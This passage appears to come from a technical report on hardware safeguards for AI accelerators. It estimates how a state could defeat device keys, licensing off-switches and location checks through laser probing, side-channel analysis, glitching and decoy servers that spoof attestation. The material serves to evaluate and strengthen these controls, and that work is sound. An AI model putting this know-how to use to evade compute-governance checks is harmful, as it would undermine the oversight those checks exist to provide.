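The Xilinx attack also weakens the case for relying on tamper evidence. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (Skorobogatov, 2011) stated that invasive attacks leave evidence or even destroy the device. But the Xilinx chip came with the back of its die exposed, so the team did not have to open anything. Large accelerators also sit face down in their packages, with the back of the die towards the cooler. An inspector might therefore find only signs that somebody had removed the cooler and connected equipment to the power supply.

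### What changes on a leading-edge accelerator

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated extracting a device key from a leading-edge AI accelerator by opening or probing it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wrote that an attacker could potentially extract Nvidia's keys with ion beams or laser microscopes. For the laser, they cited work by Krachenfels and colleagues on older and simpler chips, so they were inferring that it would work on Nvidia's. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* also found little public success with invasive attacks on phones' main processors. However, governments do not publish such work, so the lack of public results is weak evidence that these attacks can't be done.

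Small features make laser attacks harder. The Berlin team's laser spot was about a micrometre across, and a special lens placed against the silicon can shrink the spot to about 200 nm. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) concluded that at 7 nm and below, individual gates become very difficult to see even with such a lens.

But an attacker who wants a key has to read memory cells, not gates, and the size of those cells depends on the designer. The cells in the 20 nm Xilinx chip measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, far larger than the process required. Ordinary memory cells in TSMC's 5 nm process, to which Nvidia's H100 is closely related, occupy about 0.021 square micrometres, roughly 1/400 of that area. Even the smaller laser spot would cover more than one such cell. Krachenfels and colleagues suspected that neural networks could untangle the overlapping signals, but had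 not tested this. A designer should therefore hold keys in the smallest cells available and surround them with changing data, which made the microcontroller attack eight times more expensive.

Small features also hinder ion beams, though perhaps less than process names suggest. Petrie (2025) argued in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that features on processes below 7 nm are too small for most common ion-beam tools to resolve. But "7 nm" is a label, and the narrowest wires on such chips are nearer 20 nm wide, with much wider ones in the upper layers. Anderson put the useful resolution of ion beams below 10 nm. The greater difficulty is probably reaching one narrow wire under many layers without damaging its neighbours, which chip makers practise when they repair prototypes.

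Adding metal layers protects only the front of the chip. By 2007, seven layers were enough to make laser attacks from the front difficult, and researchers began attacking from the back.

Stacked memory offers little protection when the stacks sit beside the processor die, as they do on the H100. Bonding memory or a second processor on top of the processor die would cover one of its faces, and an attacker might have to separate the dies without breaking the circuit.

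A bigger change may come from back-side power delivery, a new chip design that moves the power wires to the back of the die. Metal blocks infrared light, so these wires should obstruct the laser. An attacker who removed them would cut off the power the chip needs during the measurement. This reasoning rests on how the attack works, and no one seems to have published a test on an accelerator. Chip makers will need new ways to find faults in these chips, and a state with its own semiconductor industry will have access to those methods.

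### Recognising a chip without a stored key

If a chip's keys may leak, a verifier could identify the chip by its hardware instead. Tee and Happel wrote a program in which parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Manufacturing variation makes the order in which they succeed differ slightly between GPUs, and the order also changes with a random number the verifier sends. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

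The method is far from ready for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. At the speed of light, that is enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel had also not established whether the fingerprint survives a restart or a change of temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate it.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

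Petrie, who also led the work on flexHEGs, proposed a licensing design that spreads the blocking logic across the whole die. Thousands of small security blocks each control a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right. Each block works on its own:

1. At power-on its usage allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, through the owner, to the authority that issues licences.
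3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, adds to the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the function it controls.

The design needs neither a clock nor memory that survives a power cut. The random number stops the owner from using a licence twice. The block holds only a public key, so an attacker with a probe or laser has no secret to extract from it.

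The area claim holds up. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks then contain

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. This counts transistors rather than area. Logic usually takes more room per transistor than memory, and the blocks also need wiring, but even double the estimate would be only 1% of the die.

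Redundancy makes editing the chip much harder. Suppose an attacker must bypass all 10,000 blocks and each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance of finishing with a working chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99% per edit, it rises to 37%. If an edit took one hour at $100, editing each chip would cost $1 million and occupy one machine for more than a year. Editing the 1,000 chips in the running example would use the state's entire $1 billion. The one-hour figure is only an assumption, but the example shows how much the design raises the difficulty and cost of attacking block by block.

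These sums depend on whether the attacker has to defeat every block. Petrie says in one place that it does, but elsewhere says that defeating a majority would be enough. Accelerators can work with some parts switched off. Nvidia enables at most 132 of the 144 processing units on the H100's die, which lets it sell chips with defects. If each block locked only its own unit, the owner could unlock as many units as it needed and ignore the rest. The blocks therefore have to sit on paths that the whole chip shares. Petrie proposes an audit of the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path.

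A more serious weakness is that 10,000 copies of one design share its flaws. An attacker who found a mistake in the signature check or stole the authority's private key could open all of them at once. The random number generators could also be attacked together. Anderson notes that temperature and supply voltage can disturb such circuits, and both can affect the whole chip. If the numbers began to repeat, old licences would work again. Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness and mixing different block designs on each chip.

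Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once the designer adds protection against leaks through power use and radiation, along with detectors for voltage and laser glitches. Much of this objection does not apply to the main design, because protection against leaks hides secrets, and a block that checks a signature with a public key holds no secrets. The block still needs glitch detectors, because an attacker could try to make it accept a false licence.

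The chip also has room for larger blocks. 10,000 blocks would take up 1.25% of the chip at 100,000 transistors each, and 5% at 400,000 each. A designer could keep to the original 0.5% by using 1,000 blocks of 400,000 transistors, but an attacker would then have only a tenth as many blocks to defeat.

Ansari's objection is stronger against the alternative blocks that Petrie suggests in case somebody breaks public-key cryptography. One alternative stores a secret encryption key in each block, so the block does need protection against leaks. Petrie gives the area of a protected encryption circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process. This must be a mistake, because only a few dozen gates would fit in that space, and the area of these blocks needs a new estimate.

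Another option uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences over five years, an owner who kept every licence would know up to half the bits. Petrie calculates that the owner would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request, which takes 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one per second.

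That is too optimistic if the owner can restart the chip to get a new request, because some requests will happen to ask for more of the known bits. The owner knows each requested bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time, so each attempt succeeds with probability (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one or two seconds per attempt, the owner would need three to six weeks on average. The owner can run the guesses for all the blocks in parallel, so having thousands of blocks adds little delay.

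The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that attacks its chips openly as a more ambitious case. Nobody appears to have built the design, so its resistance has only been calculated, not tested. A test chip with a few hundred blocks, made on an advanced process, would let an ion-beam team measure how often a bypass succeeds and how long it takes. These measurements would replace the assumptions in the estimate above.

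## Judging whether keys leak through power use, radiation and timing

The licensing blocks in Petrie's main design hold no secret, but a chip that proves its identity must hold a secret device key to sign with. The owner may be able to learn that key without touching the silicon by measuring a side channel, an unintended signal such as power use or radiation that reveals a secret. This usually requires a small probe, a fast oscilloscope and a way to make the chip use its key, and it normally doesn't destroy the chip.

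### How power use gives away a key

A logic gate draws much of its current when its output changes. Raising a wire from 0 to 1 takes about CV² of energy from the supply, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage, while keeping a wire at 0 takes almost none. A register that goes from 0000 to 1111 therefore draws more current than one that goes from 0000 to 0001. The changing currents also radiate, and a probe less than a millimetre wide can pick up the field above one part of the chip.

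Timing can leak a key too. If a program does an extra multiplication for every 1 bit in the key, its running time reveals how many 1s the key has.

A single measurement ("trace") usually contains far more noise than signal, so attackers use statistics. To attack AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm, they proceed as follows:

1. They have the chip encrypt many known messages and record a trace of each.
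2. They take one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values. For each value, they calculate an intermediate result that the chip would have produced for each message, and count the 1s in it.
3. They compare each of the 256 sets of predictions with the traces. The correlation ρ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.
4. The right guess gives the highest correlation, and they move on to the next byte.

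A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so the attackers test 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

### How many measurements an attack needs

Mangard, Oswald and Popp give the standard estimate in their textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*. The number of traces is

n = 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)))²,

where ρ is the correlation for the right guess. At the usual confidence level of 99.99%, z is 3.719. This is the probability that the right guess scores higher than any particular wrong one. For small correlations the formula reduces to about 28/ρ², so a designer who cuts the correlation by a factor of ten makes the attacker collect 100 times as many traces.

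| Correlation | Traces needed | Recording time at 20 traces a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 2 minutes |
| 0.01 | 277,000 | 4 hours |
| 0.001 | 28 million | 16 days |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 billion | 4 years |

Published attacks cover most of this range. *Accelerating Correlation Power Analysis Using Graphics Processing Units* (Gamaarachchi, Ragel and Jayasinghe, 2014) puts a typical attack on unprotected AES at a few thousand traces, which corresponds to a correlation near 0.1. *A High-Performance Implementation of DPA on Graphics Cards* (2011) mentions research attacks that used up to 100 million traces, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.0005. A state could record more traces, and could record them on several chips at once if the chips share a key.

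The formula assumes the attacker has lined up the traces in time. If the chip's clock drifts, the same operation falls at a different point in each trace and the correlation drops.

### Experiments on GPUs

A GPU's power use can leak a key even though the chip runs thousands of operations at once. When many threads encrypt with the same key, an attacker who knows their inputs can predict their combined power use. *Electro-magnetic Analysis of GPU-based AES Implementation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used this simultaneous leakage to attack AES on a GPU, and Gao and Zhou (2020) developed general models of it for Nvidia's programmable GPUs. Researchers had already extracted a full 16-byte AES key from an Nvidia Tesla by measuring its power use. CPS-VO, a research archive, lists a timing attack that extracted a private key from a GPU running RSA, an older signature and encryption method.

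In these experiments, the key belonged to an ordinary program running on the GPU's arithmetic units. A governed chip would normally keep its device key in a small security processor, which runs different code and draws much less power. The results show that GPUs leak, but not how many traces an attacker would need to recover a device key.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, targeted a different secret, the weights of a neural network. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they need protection when one party's model runs on hardware that another party holds. They attacked two Nvidia Jetsons, small computers for cameras, robots and drones. They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe between capacitors on the board.

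A GPU computes each output of a network as a running sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If the attacker knows the inputs and the sum so far, the next sum depends on only one or a few unknown weights. For each 16-bit weight, the team tested about 35,000 candidates and chose the one that best matched the traces.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic cores | 128 | 1,024 |
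| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Recording time | 10 days | 1 day |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters extracted from the main test network | 9,564 | 316 |

These are small parts of a network with millions of weights. At six minutes per weight, extracting five million would take one machine 57 years, but the work divides easily, and 1,000 machines could do it in three weeks. Horvath and colleagues thought extracting a full model was beyond their own means but within those of a state.

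The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) concluded from this work that even commercial, closed-source GPU platforms are susceptible. The measurements support that conclusion for two small Jetson boards. For data-centre GPUs, Horvath and colleagues only sketched an approach, which is to find the processing units running the model and place a probe over each. This would take more effort on chips with more units, and an H100 has up to 132, compared with one and eight on the Jetsons. Newer kinds of accelerator may not be safer. Sapui's *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (2026) studied designs for small devices, including some that compute inside memory, and found that their tolerance of random noise did not make them resistant to deliberate physical attacks.

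Nvidia acknowledged the Jetson findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which is no help when the user is the attacker.

### Reading a signing key from an 8 nm chip

Attestation often uses a signature method called ECDSA, which has a weak point that AES lacks. For every signature, the chip picks a new random number k, the nonce. It calculates a public value r from k, and then

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n,

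where z is a fingerprint of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who sees the signature knows r, s and z. An attacker who also learns k can calculate the private key directly:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n.

One leaked nonce is therefore enough to recover the key. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of nonces can also be enough, because an attacker can combine several signatures to solve for the key.

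Each signature uses a new nonce, so the attacker cannot average out the noise over thousands of signatures. The attacker instead trains a classifier on traces from a chip of the same type, for which the nonces are known, and uses it to read an unknown nonce from a single trace.

In *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks*, Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues (2025) attacked a Fairphone 4, a smartphone with an 8 nm processor. They removed the processor's plastic package, placed a probe on the die and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, computed signatures. For each bit of the secret nonce, OpenSSL either swaps two large numbers or leaves them alone. To take the same time in both cases, it expands the bit into whole words of 1s or 0s, which makes the bit easier to detect.

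With the signing program fixed to one processor core, the team collected two million training traces in less than 24 hours. They then recovered 505 of the 521 nonce bits from one signature and 517 from another. There are about three billion possibilities for which four bits were wrong in the second case, and a computer can check each against the public signature.

The attack was harder under ordinary Android. Training took five days, only 11 of 20 recorded signatures seemed to suit the classifier, and the two the team analysed gave 416 and 387 correct bits. An attacker would probably have to combine several such signatures, but an owner can request as many as the chip allows.

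This chip is much denser than the 20 nm one that Krachenfels and colleagues read with a laser, so small transistors alone do not stop electromagnetic attacks. But the target was a general-purpose processor with no special physical protection, running at under 800 MHz because the phone was otherwise nearly idle. Oberhansl and colleagues did not test tamper-resistant security chips, and they recommended certified ones for critical uses.

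### EUCLEAK

A certified chip can have the same kind of flaw. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts ECDSA private keys from Infineon security chips. He demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. The time the chip took to calculate k⁻¹ depended on the number it was inverting, and an electromagnetic recording revealed the differences in timing.

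Roche reported that the attack needed a few minutes of recording and equipment that cost about $11,000. The flaw had lasted through 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the highest certification levels. It was in a software library that many Infineon security controllers and TPMs use, according to heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*. NCC Group, a security company, later repeated the attack at someone else's request (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

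The vulnerability scored only 4.9 out of 10 for severity. The scoring system gives a lower score to attacks that need physical access, which is reasonable for a token that a thief might hold for an hour but not for a governed chip that its owner already possesses.

EUCLEAK's method is a class break, but the attacker still has to measure each device to get its key. Suppose a governed chip had a similar flaw and each key took an hour to extract, including handling. One workstation running 12 hours a day would collect the running example's 1,000 keys in 12 weeks, for a tiny fraction of the state's $1 billion.

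YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later do not have the flaw, but owners cannot update the firmware on older ones. Similarly, a designer who puts a governed chip's signing code in read-only memory prevents the owner from altering it, but also prevents the maker from repairing it.

### Defences and their costs

Constant-time code takes the same steps and the same time whatever the secret is. It runs somewhat slower because it always does as much work as the slowest case requires. It would have prevented EUCLEAK, and *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* lists several other physical attacks on ECDSA that depended on flaws such code does not have. However, the data itself can still affect power use, and the Fairphone attack exploited this.

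Masking splits a secret s into two random shares. The chip picks a random number a and calculates b = s XOR a, which flips the bits of s wherever a has a 1. It then works with a and b, and picks a new a each time. Neither share alone reveals anything about s, so the attacker has to combine the signals from both. If each share leaks with correlation ρ, the combined signal has a correlation of roughly ρ² at best, and the number of traces needed rises from 28/ρ² to about 28/ρ⁴. That is an increase from 2,750 to 277,000 traces at a correlation of 0.1, and from 277,000 to 2.8 billion at 0.01, so masking works best on a chip whose signal is already weak.

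Masking with two shares doubles the storage. Multiplying two masked values takes four partial products instead of one, or nine with three shares, and the chip needs a steady supply of random numbers. Masking is also easy to get wrong. *CopyCat* (2020), which attacked protected programs by tracing their instructions, examined Libgcrypt, a cryptographic library that masked its ECDSA calculation with a random number. The library processed that number with the same leaky function the mask was meant to protect, so the attacker could recover the mask as well. Oberhansl and colleagues tested a random mask that other researchers had proposed for OpenSSL's swap step and still found a strong leak.

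Limiting how often the chip uses its key reduces the number of traces an attacker can record. In ECDSA, the attacker can target the fixed private key d as well as the nonce, because the chip multiplies d by a different, known r in every signature. A chip that answers one location check an hour for four years signs about 35,000 times. By the formula above, a correlation just under 0.03 would then be enough to recover the key. The chip has to enforce the limit itself and count each signature before computing it, or the owner could record the signal and cut the power before the counter changes. However, a chip that has reached the limit can no longer prove its identity.

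Temporary keys let a chip sign often while rarely using its device key. The device key could sign a certificate for a new temporary key once a week, and the temporary key would then answer that week's checks. Over four years the device key would sign about 208 times, and an attacker with so few traces would need a correlation of about 0.35. Neither temporary keys nor a use limit offers much protection against attacks that need only a few signatures, such as EUCLEAK.

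For encryption, the chip can derive each temporary key from a protected root key in a series of steps, one for each bit of a session number. Each intermediate key then processes at most two different inputs, which is too few for the ordinary correlation attack, however often the attacker repeats the measurement. Thirty-two steps provide more than four billion temporary keys. An attacker with a trained classifier might still learn something about a key from a single step.

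Designers can also weaken the signal before it gets out. The IBM 4758, a security module that banks used in the early 2000s, had solid aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply. *Tamper Resistance* notes that IBM put the shield inside the tamper-sensing membrane so that an attacker could not cut a slot in it to use as an antenna. An accelerator that draws hundreds of watts is harder to enclose, but the designer could filter only the security processor's power supply. Noise from the rest of the chip gives less protection than it seems to, because the owner can leave the arithmetic units idle while the security processor signs.

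### Testing a chip for leaks

Laboratories often look for leaks without attempting a full attack. They record one set of traces with a fixed secret and another with random secrets, and calculate at each moment

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where m is the average signal in each set, v its variance and n the number of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak, though not every leak is strong enough to give up a key.

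A pass on the t-test means little without the number of traces. Because t grows with the square root of that number, a leak with a t of 1 after one million traces, the number Oberhansl and colleagues used, would reach about 10 after 100 million. If the chip enforces a limit of 35,000 signatures, a pass at several million traces leaves a comfortable margin against correlation attacks. Without a limit, the owner can keep recording traces for years.

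The choice of probe also matters. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues at first found no useful signal at the chip's surface, but found one at nearby capacitors. A probe for higher frequencies later picked up a signal at the surface too. A test meant to represent an attack by a state should therefore let the laboratory try many positions and probes, load known keys into practice chips and switch off other circuits. It should also look for leaks that appear only when two shares are combined, since the basic test can miss them.

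### What a stolen device key allows

Side channels are only one way to get a chip's device key. The chip's owner can also use lasers or probes, or eavesdrop on a server's memory bus. Once the owner has the key, they can forge the chip's signatures on any computer.

| What the owner wants | Is the device key enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| To report a false location | Yes | An ordinary computer at the expected place |
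| To report false firmware or usage | Yes | Nothing, if the verifier relies on signatures alone |
| To obtain a model meant only for genuine chips | Usually | A sender that trusts attestation |
| To run altered firmware | No | A way past secure boot |
| To run without a licence | No | A way past the licence check, or the issuer's private key |
| To impersonate other chips | No | The same attack on each of them |

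The next attestation would normally reveal that an owner had got past secure boot, because the measurements would no longer match. With the device key, the owner can sign the expected measurements on another computer and keep the altered firmware hidden. The device key does not help the owner get past the licence check, which uses only the issuer's public key.

A state would probably benefit most from using stolen keys to run decoys that answer location checks for chips it has moved. In the running example, the state could extract 1,000 keys, move those chips to a secret site and leave a few ordinary computers to answer for them. Remote checks would still show all 100,000 chips in the declared data centres.

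Demanding the result of a large calculation that only an accelerator can finish in time may not expose the decoys, because the moved accelerators could do the calculation and send them the results. The extra network delay is tiny compared with a calculation that takes seconds. The signatures will not reveal the theft, but if the verifier discovers it another way, it can stop accepting the stolen keys. An inspector who counted the accelerators in the racks would find 1,000 missing, unless the state had replaced them with broken ones.

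## Judging whether a glitch can make the chip skip a check

To run altered firmware or compute without a licence, the owner has to defeat the chip's check. One way is fault injection, which means briefly disturbing the chip so that it computes wrongly or skips a step. Engineers call a single disturbance a glitch.

### How a rejection becomes an acceptance

During each cycle of a chip's clock, signals pass through a chain of gates, and at the end of the cycle the registers store whatever has arrived. If the supply voltage drops briefly, the gates slow down and some registers store a wrong value. Shortening one clock cycle has the same effect. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in one region of the chip, and a laser pulse frees electric charge in the silicon, which can flip a single bit.

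A simple signature check has three steps:

1. Test the signature and store 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is not.
2. If the result is 0, jump to the code that halts the chip.
3. Run the firmware.

If a glitch makes the processor skip step 2, it runs firmware that it has just rejected. An expired licence can pass in the same way. The glitch does not break the cryptography, so a longer key would not help.

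Most glitches either have no effect or crash the chip, so the attacker restarts it and tries again with slightly different timing. The average time to succeed is the time per try divided by the success rate. A glitch that works 1% of the time at 200 tries a second takes half a second on average, while one that works 10% of the time at three tries a second takes more than three seconds.

### Two attacks with cheap equipment

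A glitch affects only one start of the chip. To keep running altered firmware, the owner must repeat the glitch at every start, usually with a small device (an "implant") wired to the board. An inspector might find the implant. But if the altered firmware reads out a secret, the owner can keep the secret and remove the equipment. Two attacks published in 2021 let the attacker either repeat the glitch with an implant or extract a secret.

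*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip with a built-in GPU that Tesla and Mercedes have used in cars. The chip's read-only start-up code contains a loader for factory testing, which runs any code it receives without checking a signature. Fuses disable the loader on chips that Nvidia sells. A voltage glitch made the chip get the fuse check wrong and start the loader. The team could then read the start-up code and the keys that decrypt later firmware. Leaked source code for the previous Tegra generation had helped them greatly, and a state might get similar help from an insider.

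In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked the AMD Secure Processor, a small security processor inside AMD's Epyc server chips. At start-up, this processor compares the public key used to check firmware with a stored fingerprint. They substituted their own key and glitched the comparison by sending false commands to the regulator that supplies the processor's voltage.

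| | Nvidia Tegra X2 | AMD Epyc (three generations) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Development board and a transistor, described as cheap | $30 microcontroller and $12 programmer |
| First success | After about 8 hours | Within 6 hours |
| Success rate after tuning | Not stated | 0.13% to 0.20% per try |
| Time per try | Not stated | 3.14 seconds |
| Wait after tuning | Under 10 seconds, usually under 2 | 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average |
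| Lasting gain | Start-up code and decryption keys | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

The waits for a successful glitch on AMD chips do not quite match the success rates, which imply average waits of 27 to 41 minutes. Buhren and Krachenfels cautioned that successes were unevenly spread over time, so the averages do not reliably indicate the longest wait.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. On its newest generation at the time, the attestation key depended on the firmware's version numbers, so an update produced a new key and verifiers could refuse the old one. The chip calculated the secret for version v by applying a one-way function 255 − v times to a starting secret. Someone who knew the secret for version 5 could therefore calculate the one for version 4, but not the one for version 6. The glitch let the attackers present their own code as version 255,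 which gave them the starting secret, and from it they derived the keys for every version. As a result, a firmware update cannot restore trust in a chip after this attack.

### The RP2350 challenge

Neither of those chips had effective protection against glitches. But the RP2350, an 80-cent microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, has four glitch detectors, start-up code hardened against faults, and a coprocessor that double-checks values and adds random delays. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip. Nobody succeeded within a month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

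Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners in January 2025 and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired. One winner, the security company IOActive, used an ion beam to read the fuses. The other four attacks used glitches. *Security through Transparency* by Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) explained how some of them avoided the detectors.

| Attacker | Disturbance | Result | Why the detectors missed it |
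|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Voltage drop on the fuse memory's own supply | The chip read a fixed test value in place of its security settings and allowed debugging | They did not monitor that supply |
| Muench | Voltage drop on the main supply | The chip restarted into unsigned code | Their calibration assumed a faster clock than the chip was using |
| Courdesses | Laser pulse | The signature check examined a genuine program while the chip loaded another | The light reached only a small area |
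| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | The chip failed to lock the memory that held the secret | The pulses reached only a small area |

Raspberry Pi said it had lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* reported that commercial laser equipment costs up to $150,000 and cheaper systems cost about $10,000. It also reported plans for a home-built system that would cost about $500.

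The detectors made ordinary voltage glitches much harder. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) measured how often a glitch disrupted a test program without setting off a detector. The best rate was almost 14% when the detectors were ineffective, nearly 7% at their second-highest sensitivity, and about one in 625,000 at their highest.

At 30 tries a second, a success rate of one in 625,000 still means a success in under six hours on average. But the test program ran the vulnerable instruction over and over, and IOActive thought a real attack with this method might take months. Having to restart the chip between tries also slows an attack. At 3.14 seconds per try, as in the AMD attack, the same success rate would mean an average wait of 23 days.

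In July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, that fixed most of the flaws. The laser attack in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* still succeeded on one A4 with its detectors set to maximum sensitivity. The equipment cost about $250,000, and the attacker had to expose the back of the die. After calibration, the laser restored debug access in as little as five seconds.

The A4 stores its ban on debugging in eight copies, but a single register can override them all while the chip is running. The laser set two bits in that register. The secret was still locked, because the chip's firmware locks it at every start. The attacker therefore repeated the laser attack in a recovery mode that halts the chip before the firmware runs.

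### Three checks that must fail together

A designer can repeat a check so that skipping one instruction is not enough. Suppose a glitch defeats a check once in 1,000 tries and the owner tries once a second. The average wait is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the owner must defeat three independent checks during the same start, the chance per try is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion,

and the average wait is a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

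The checks are independent only if defeating one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If all three read the same stored result, a glitch that changes it from "invalid" to "valid" defeats them all, and the wait returns to 17 minutes. One long voltage drop that covers all three checks could do the same. The compiler, which translates the designer's code into machine instructions, can also merge repeated checks because they look redundant. NCC Group therefore advises developers to confirm that the compiled code still contains the protection.

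Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of having three checks. If a share c of successful glitches defeats all three at once, the chance of getting past them all on each try is roughly c/1,000 plus one in a billion.

| Successful glitches that defeat all three checks | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 32 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 days |
| 1 in 100 | 28 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 2.8 hours |
| All | 17 minutes |

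The owner can also get better at defeating each check. If practice raised the success rate per check from one in 1,000 to one in ten, defeating three independent checks would again take only 17 minutes on average. *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (2021) described a much more reliable attack on a small chip built to guard secrets, in which one type of fault worked 97% of the time. Three independent faults at that rate would all succeed in 91% of attempts.

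A state could also attack 1,000 chips in parallel, and would then wait about 12 days for its first success against the three independent checks. One success would be enough if it revealed a secret shared by every chip of that design. If the state had to bypass the licence check separately on every chip, each one would still take an average of 32 years.

A designer can make the checks more independent by putting them in separate circuits with separate power supplies and running them at different times. Petrie's proposed off-switch takes this idea furthest, with thousands of licensing blocks, though disturbing a shared power supply could still affect many of them.

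### Random timing, failing closed and limiting attempts

A random delay before a check makes the glitch harder to time. If the check could happen at any of 1,000 moments, a glitch aimed at one of them would miss 999 times out of 1,000, and the 17-minute wait would become 12 days. But Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal the RP2350's random delays, which would let an attacker time the glitch to match. Random delays also do little to protect a setting stored in a register. The laser attack on the A4 changed such a setting while the chip was waiting, so the attacker did not have to hit a particular moment.

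A check fails closed if the chip stays blocked unless every step succeeds. The Tegra X2 did the opposite, since one wrong branch in the code led to a loader that accepted anything. A safer design starts in the blocked state and requires a long, specific pattern of bits to leave it, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce that pattern. On the A4, laser pulses cleared bits across an area of about 53 by 25 micrometres but set the two debugging bits at only two spots. Letting zeros mean "blocked" was therefore sensible, but two bits were too few to stop an attacker who could aim the laser.

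The chip's response to an alarm matters as much as the detector. The RP2350 restarts after an alarm, so the attacker can try again. Suppose instead that a chip permanently disabled itself after 100 alarms, every failed try caused an alarm, and one try in 625,000 succeeded. The owner would then destroy about 6,250 chips for each success. In the running example, the state would use up its 100,000 accelerators and obtain about 16 altered ones, far short of 1,000.

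Ordinary electrical noise could also use up the 100 alarms. As with a limit on signatures, the chip would have to count each attempt before starting the check and cancel the count only after a normal start.

### From small chips to an accelerator

An accelerator's die is roughly 150 times larger than the RP2350's, which measures 5.3 square millimetres. The larger size offers little protection, because the attacker needs to disturb only the small processor that handles security. AMD's Epyc processors are large server chips, and a microcontroller that fits inside the server was enough to attack them. Accelerators also get their power from regulators on the board, where the owner can reach them.

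These success rates may not apply to other chips, however, because they depend on each chip's circuits, code and power supply. Nvidia confirmed the Tegra X2 flaw and told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. It has also patented a detector that uses circuits on one power supply to monitor another. No one appears to have published an independent glitch test of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, so it is unclear how well they would resist glitching.

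Laser attacks should be harder on an accelerator because the laser spot is much wider than the chip's smallest memory cells, so setting exactly two bits would be difficult. But an attacker who only wants the processor to skip an instruction may not need such precision, and the back of the die is easy to reach.

If an accelerator were as weak as AMD's processors were in 2021, the state in the running example could extract 1,000 device keys in three weeks with ten workstations running around the clock. This assumes five hours per chip, including the glitch. Preparing one of the AMD systems took under four hours. Implants in 1,000 servers would cost only about $42,000 at the AMD attack's equipment prices, but inspectors could find them because they would have to stay in the servers.

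A buyer should ask how many glitches a laboratory tried, by which methods and on which power supplies. If N tries produce no success, the true success rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take three billion tries without a success, or 95 years at one a second, so the laboratory can't test the 32-year claim directly. It has to measure how often glitches defeat each check separately, then look for a single glitch that defeats them all.

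## Judging the server around the chip: memory buses and confidential computing

An accelerator gets its programs and data from the host, an ordinary processor in the same server. If a safeguard relies on the host, the owner can attack the host instead of the accelerator. Three attacks on Intel and AMD server processors, published in 2025, used equipment that cost between €50 and about $1,000.

### From the host processor to the GPU

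Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect programs and data from whoever runs the machine. The typical customer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and does not want the cloud company to see inside it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

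In all three, the processor keeps other software out of the protected memory. It also encrypts that memory, because the memory chips sit outside the processor on plug-in boards called DIMMs. The wires between the DIMMs and the processor are the memory bus.

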